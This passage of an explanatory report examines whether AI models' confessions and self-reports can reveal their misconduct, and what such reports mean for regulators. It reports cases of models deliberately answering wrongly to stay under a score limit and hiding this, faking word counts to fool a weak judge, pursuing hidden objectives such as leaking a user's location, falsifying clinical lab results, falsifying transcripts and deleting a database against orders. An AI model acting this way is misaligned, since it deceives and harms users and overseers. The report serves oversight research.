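By the same reasoning, training could discourage a model from confessing subtle misconduct, which is where an investigator most needs a confession. Suppose the judge would notice an unreported trick only 1% of the time, but would misunderstand a true explanation of it 5% of the time and mark the report down. The model would then score higher on average by leaving the trick out of its report.

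### What GPT-5 Thinking admitted

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks that were unlike its training and likely to provoke misconduct. *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth* reports 12 evaluations, which covered following instructions, resisting attempts to get round the model's rules, giving accurate answers and trying to write a script that ran in essentially zero seconds, which is impossible. In 11 of them, the model confessed at least half the time when it had misbehaved.

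Five of the evaluations tested for hallucination, where a model presents invented information as fact. These are the combined results:

| | Confessed | Did not confess |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated | 39.2% | 2.9% |
| Did not hallucinate | 11.0% | 42.2% |

The model therefore admitted about 93% of its hallucinations (39.2 out of 42.1). It also falsely confessed in about a fifth of the answers where it had not hallucinated (11.0 out of 53.2). The four figures add up to 95.3%, and the article does not account for the rest.

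The model could also admit deliberate deception. VentureBeat's *The truth serum for AI* describes a test with a hidden rule that the model's knowledge would be erased if it scored above 50%. The model answered half the questions wrong on purpose and hid this in its main answer, but wrote in its confession that "we sabotaged half of them".

It is less clear how much of this came from the training. Barak and colleagues compared confessions before and after a newer, somewhat improved version of the training. When the model had done nothing wrong, training made little difference, because the untrained model usually reported this correctly. When the model had misbehaved, the trained version was more likely to state that it had broken a specific instruction and less likely to write that it was unsure.

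Results on one test seemed to get worse after training. The model often admitted that it had submitted wrong answers but left out that it had done so to stay below the 50% limit. An investigator reading such a confession would not learn why the model gave wrong answers.

The training may have made the reports more thorough without making the model more honest. OpenAI's researchers looked for deliberate omissions among the failed confessions and found none before or after training, so there was little lying to remove. The tests gave the model reasons to misbehave but little reason to lie about it afterwards. An agent that expects to be shut down if it confesses might behave differently.

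### Training with a judge that could not count

OpenAI also tested what happens when the judge is easy to fool. The task was to write text with a set number of words in each sentence, for example a letter that alternated between sentences of 12 and 18 words. A weaker model that was bad at counting judged both the answers and the confessions. GPT-5 Thinking learned to put "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence whether or not the number was right, and the judge often accepted these counts.

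As training went on, the judge caught fewer of the wrong answers. The same judge scored the confessions, yet they became more accurate, until the model admitted nearly all its failures to follow the word counts. This supports the argument that admitting a trick can be easier than defending it, at least when the judge can easily check the admission. Checking a word count is much easier than checking an agent's reason for using a password it found.

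An independent reproduction with Qwen3-8B, a much smaller open model, had a similar but more limited result. A program counted the words and rewarded accurate confessions, so the model had no weak judge to exploit. Its confessions became more honest with training, and stayed that way when an instruction warned that failed answers would count against it. When an instruction told the model always to claim full compliance, only about 3% of its confessions about failed answers were honest. A company or user who can write an agent's instructions might therefore be able to stop it from admitting failures.

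### Errors that the model does not recognise

Almost all the missed confessions in OpenAI's tests came from ambiguous instructions or from the model failing to detect its own mistake. For example, a model that invents a date and treats it as correct will report that its answer was accurate. The report honestly reflects the model's assessment, but it is wrong.

The Qwen3-8B reproduction found some support for this explanation. When untrained models had to number every word before confessing, most of the incorrect confessions disappeared. The models could already find the error but often had not checked for it.

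Checking would not help if the necessary facts were missing. If the PocketOS agent really assumed that it was deleting only test data, a confession requested seconds later might have described a routine clean-up. Pilots' voluntary reports have the same limit, because a pilot who doesn't notice a mistake cannot report it. Harm does not depend on whether anyone noticed the mistake, so the incidents that models fail to confess could include some of the most severe.

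Barak and colleagues also warn that, because confessions have a fixed structure, a model may answer every question honestly and still omit a problem that nobody thought to ask about. Its chain of thought is more likely to reveal such a problem. When the researchers gave monitoring programs confessions, chains of thought or both, the programs in many cases did worse with confessions than with chains of thought. However, most of these tests measured whether a hint or bias had influenced an answer, which the confessions were not meant to report. One advantage of confessions is that they still worked when the model wrote no chain of thought.

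If developers train a model to stop doing whatever it confesses to, the model can improve its results by behaving better or by confessing less. *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* warns that confessions may lose their effectiveness for this reason. If a regulator fined companies for each confession, they would have a similar reason to prefer a model that confessed less.

### Training on false answers

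Another method, self-report fine-tuning, first trains a model to admit errors about school-level facts. For *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) wrote 385 questions and made two examples from each, one with a correct answer and one with a false answer. Each example ended with a follow-up question about whether the answer was true and an honest reply. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on all 770 examples, including the false answers, so it learned both to make mistakes and to admit them.

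The researchers then tested whether this honesty carried over to more serious misconduct. In four long tasks, the model had an ordinary job, a secret one, and instructions to hide the secret one. In one task, it had to organise a day trip while sharing the user's location with an outside email address. After each task, they asked the model whether it had a secret objective.

Without the extra training, GPT-4.1 always denied having a secret objective. The trained model nearly always admitted having one, and made false admissions in at most 1% of runs without a secret objective. Its F1 score, which combines the share of real cases found with the share of positive results that are correct, was 0.98 out of 1, against 0 without the training. Follow-up questions recovered between 28% and 100% of the objective's details, depending on the task.

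Three findings limit what an investigator could do with this:

- *The training also taught the model to give false answers.* It did so for 39% of new factual questions. When the researchers trained it only on the admissions, most of the benefit disappeared.
- *The model became less obedient.* When instructions from the system and the user conflicted, it followed the system's 61% of the time, down from 72%. Secrecy was one of the system's instructions, so some admissions may reflect disobedience as well as honesty, although the researchers doubt that this was the main cause.
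- *The model admitted what it had instructions to do, whether or not it had done it.* It had completed the secret objective in 45% to 100% of runs, depending on the task. For incident classification, the difference between trying to leak a location and leaking it may be the difference between a near miss and actual harm.

Li, Phuong and Tan also avoided the false answers by leaving the working agent unchanged and having a trained copy answer questions about the agent's transcript. This copy detected slightly fewer secret objectives and recovered noticeably fewer details, but still did far better than the untrained model.

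Other kinds of training can cause a model's reports to stop matching its behaviour. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) found that models that had become broadly misaligned after training on narrow data gave descriptions of themselves that did not always match their behaviour. The subject of the training data affected whether they matched. A developer who tests a model's honesty and then trains it further would have to repeat the test.

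Training can also teach agents to report their own misconduct during a task instead of waiting to be asked. Lee, Chen and Korbak (2026) found in *Training agents to self-report misbehavior* that much less misconduct went undetected when agents were trained this way.

### What the 4.4% figure means

OpenAI's headline result is that the probability of a "false negative" was only 4.4%, averaged across its evaluations. A reader could easily take this to mean that the model concealed 4.4% of its misconduct. But OpenAI counts unconfessed misconduct as a share of all cases, including those in which the model did nothing wrong. The share of misconduct that goes unconfessed is:

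4.4% / share of cases that involve misconduct

If a model fails to confess misconduct in 44 of 1,000 cases, the share of misconduct that goes unconfessed depends on how many of the cases involve misconduct. The share is 22% if 200 cases (20%) do, and 73% if only 60 (6%) do.

This calculation treats all the evaluations as one pool, so it cannot give the exact rate for OpenAI's tests. In the actual hallucination results, unconfessed hallucinations made up 2.9% of all answers but 6.9% of the hallucinations. OpenAI chose tasks that provoke misconduct, so the overall rate of misconduct was probably well above 6%.

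The headline figure is even less informative about ordinary use, where misconduct should be rarer. A model that misbehaved once in 1,000 tasks and never confessed would have a false-negative figure of 0.1%, which looks much better than 4.4%. A regulator should therefore ask for two separate numbers, the known cases of misconduct and the cases the model confessed to.

### When misconduct is rare

A model that confesses to most of its misconduct can still produce mainly false confessions. Suppose one task in 1,000 involves misconduct, the model confesses to 90% of it, and it falsely confesses in 5% of the other tasks. In 100,000 tasks, this gives:

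| | Confession | No confession | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misconduct | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| No misconduct | 4,995 | 94,905 | 99,900 |
| Total | 5,085 | 94,915 | 100,000 |

Only 90 of the 5,085 confessions (1.8%) are true. If a person needs ten minutes to check each confession, finding those 90 takes almost 850 hours.

Li, Phuong and Tan's method would have the same problem, despite its F1 score of 0.98. Half of their test runs had a secret objective, so false admissions were rare compared with true ones. If only one run in 1,000 had a secret objective, and the model admitted every real case but also made false admissions in 1% of the other runs, about 9% of its admissions would be true.

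A second check helps if its mistakes are unrelated to the model's. Suppose a program reads the logs of all 5,085 tasks with confessions and has the same error rates as the model. It would keep 81 of the 90 true confessions and about 250 of the false ones, so about a quarter of the remaining confessions would be true. A regulator could therefore use confessions to decide which logs to examine first, but could not treat the number of confessions as the number of incidents.

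The form covers every instruction, so a model that writes 13 words instead of 12 and a model that falsifies a medical record can both truthfully report that they "did not comply". Even if there were no false confessions, someone would still have to separate the minor failures from the serious ones.

### Estimating the incidents that nobody found

A regulator also needs to know how many incidents the self-reports missed. It can estimate this with a second list of incidents from the same period, drawn up by people who have not seen the self-reports.

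Suppose a company's agents reported 60 incidents that investigators confirmed. A separate review of the logs found 50, and 30 incidents were on both lists. The agents had therefore reported 30 of the reviewers' 50 incidents, or 60%. If they reported the same share of all incidents, their 60 reports are 60% of the total:

60 × 50 / 30 = 100

The two lists contain 80 different incidents (60 + 50 − 30), so about 20 remain undiscovered. Ecologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake from two catches.

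The estimate is too low if both sources tend to miss the same incidents, and differences in severity can easily cause this. In the next example, self-reports and the log review each cover 80% of severe incidents and 20% of minor ones.

| | True number | Self-reports | Log review | On both lists | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 50 | 40 | 40 | 32 | 50 |
| Minor | 50 | 10 | 10 | 2 | 50 |
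| All together | 100 | 50 | 50 | 34 | 74 |

The regulator gets the right answer if it estimates severe and minor incidents separately, but misses about a quarter of the incidents if it combines the lists first. It needs reliable severity ratings to separate them.

Separate estimates do not help with incidents that neither source can reveal. If another 40 incidents left no trace in the logs and the agents did not recognise them, only the true number in the table would change. This could easily happen with AI agents. Some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face falsified entries in their own transcripts, and an agent that hides an act from the logs may also leave it out of a report. Using a copy of the agent to review the logs would make this worse, because the copy may overlook the same things.

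Mistakes in matching the lists push the estimate the other way. If the regulator recognises only 20 of the 30 shared incidents in the first example, perhaps because the reports use different names for the same system, the estimate rises from 100 to 150.

### Admitting a breach and rating its harm

None of the three parts of OpenAI's confession format requires the model to report how much harm it did. An agent that deletes a database against orders breaks the same instruction whether or not the hosting company has a backup, but the harm may range from a weekend of disruption to the end of a business.

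Li, Phuong and Tan asked their trained model eight multiple-choice questions about secret objectives, honesty, compliance and harm. The questions about harm worked worst, partly because some of the secret objectives, such as booking needlessly expensive flights, were undesirable but not obviously harmful. The researchers also suspect that earlier training makes models more reluctant to describe themselves as "harmful" or "unsafe" than as "non-compliant". If so, a model might admit that it broke a rule but still understate the harm.

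In *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2025) had models score their own conduct on a "severity" scale. They gave 12 models tasks with a performance target that was hard to meet honestly. In one task, an agent recruiting for a clinical trial needed 50 eligible patients and had only 30. It changed the laboratory results of 25 others and described this as correcting data entry errors. A panel of up to four models scored each run from 0 to 5, and a score of 3 or more meant an intentional violation.

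The researchers then asked each model, in a separate session, to judge its own runs. Each of the 11 models with any violations flagged between 61% and 96% of them. GPT-5.5 flagged 14 of its 17. The agents could therefore often identify misconduct that they had nonetheless committed.

This still mostly tests whether a model admits a breach. The scale places negligence below intentional violations, so an agent that carelessly destroyed a hospital's records could score lower than one that deliberately falsified a single number. The published comparison also shows only whether a model rated its own run above or below 3, not whether it chose the right level, and no person checked the panel's scores.

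*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest test of how models rate harm, in which models rated the risk, or potential harm, of an action. Models tended to give the same action a lower risk score when it appeared in the conversation as their own earlier output than when a user presented it in a new conversation. In some cases the score fell from near the top of the scale to the bottom. Simply telling a model that it had written the action had little effect, and more reasoning did not reliably remove the bias.

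This leniency is a problem for confessions, because the developer requests them in the same conversation as the original answer. A reward for honesty might counteract it, but Khullar and colleagues did not test models trained to confess. The agents at SaaStr and PocketOS overstated the damage, so a model's rating of its own actions can be too high as well as too low.

Models have some ability to judge harm when their own actions are not involved. In *ManagerBench* (2025), they rated which of two options was more harmful, and their average ratings were similar to people's. Many of the models still chose harmful options when these helped them reach a goal. Similar averages don't show that a model would rate a particular incident correctly, since errors in opposite directions can cancel out.

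In *MHSafeEval* (2026), a model rated the severity of harm in each of 100 conversations between counsellors and clients from 1 to 5, and two experts independently judged only whether each conversation was harmful. When ratings of 2 or more were counted as harmful, the model's agreement with the experts was "fair", with a kappa between 0.33 and 0.39. This comparison could not show whether the model could tell a 2 from a 5, a distinction that decides how an authority responds.

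None of these studies compares an agent's rating of the harm it caused with the measured damage. Researchers could test this on a database with a known number of customer records and with backups hidden from the agent. After each run in which the agent damaged the data, they would ask it to rate the actual and potential harm separately. A fresh copy of the model and several people would rate the same run from the logs. Because the researchers would know what was lost and what the agent could see, they could tell whether a wrong rating came from leniency or from missing facts.
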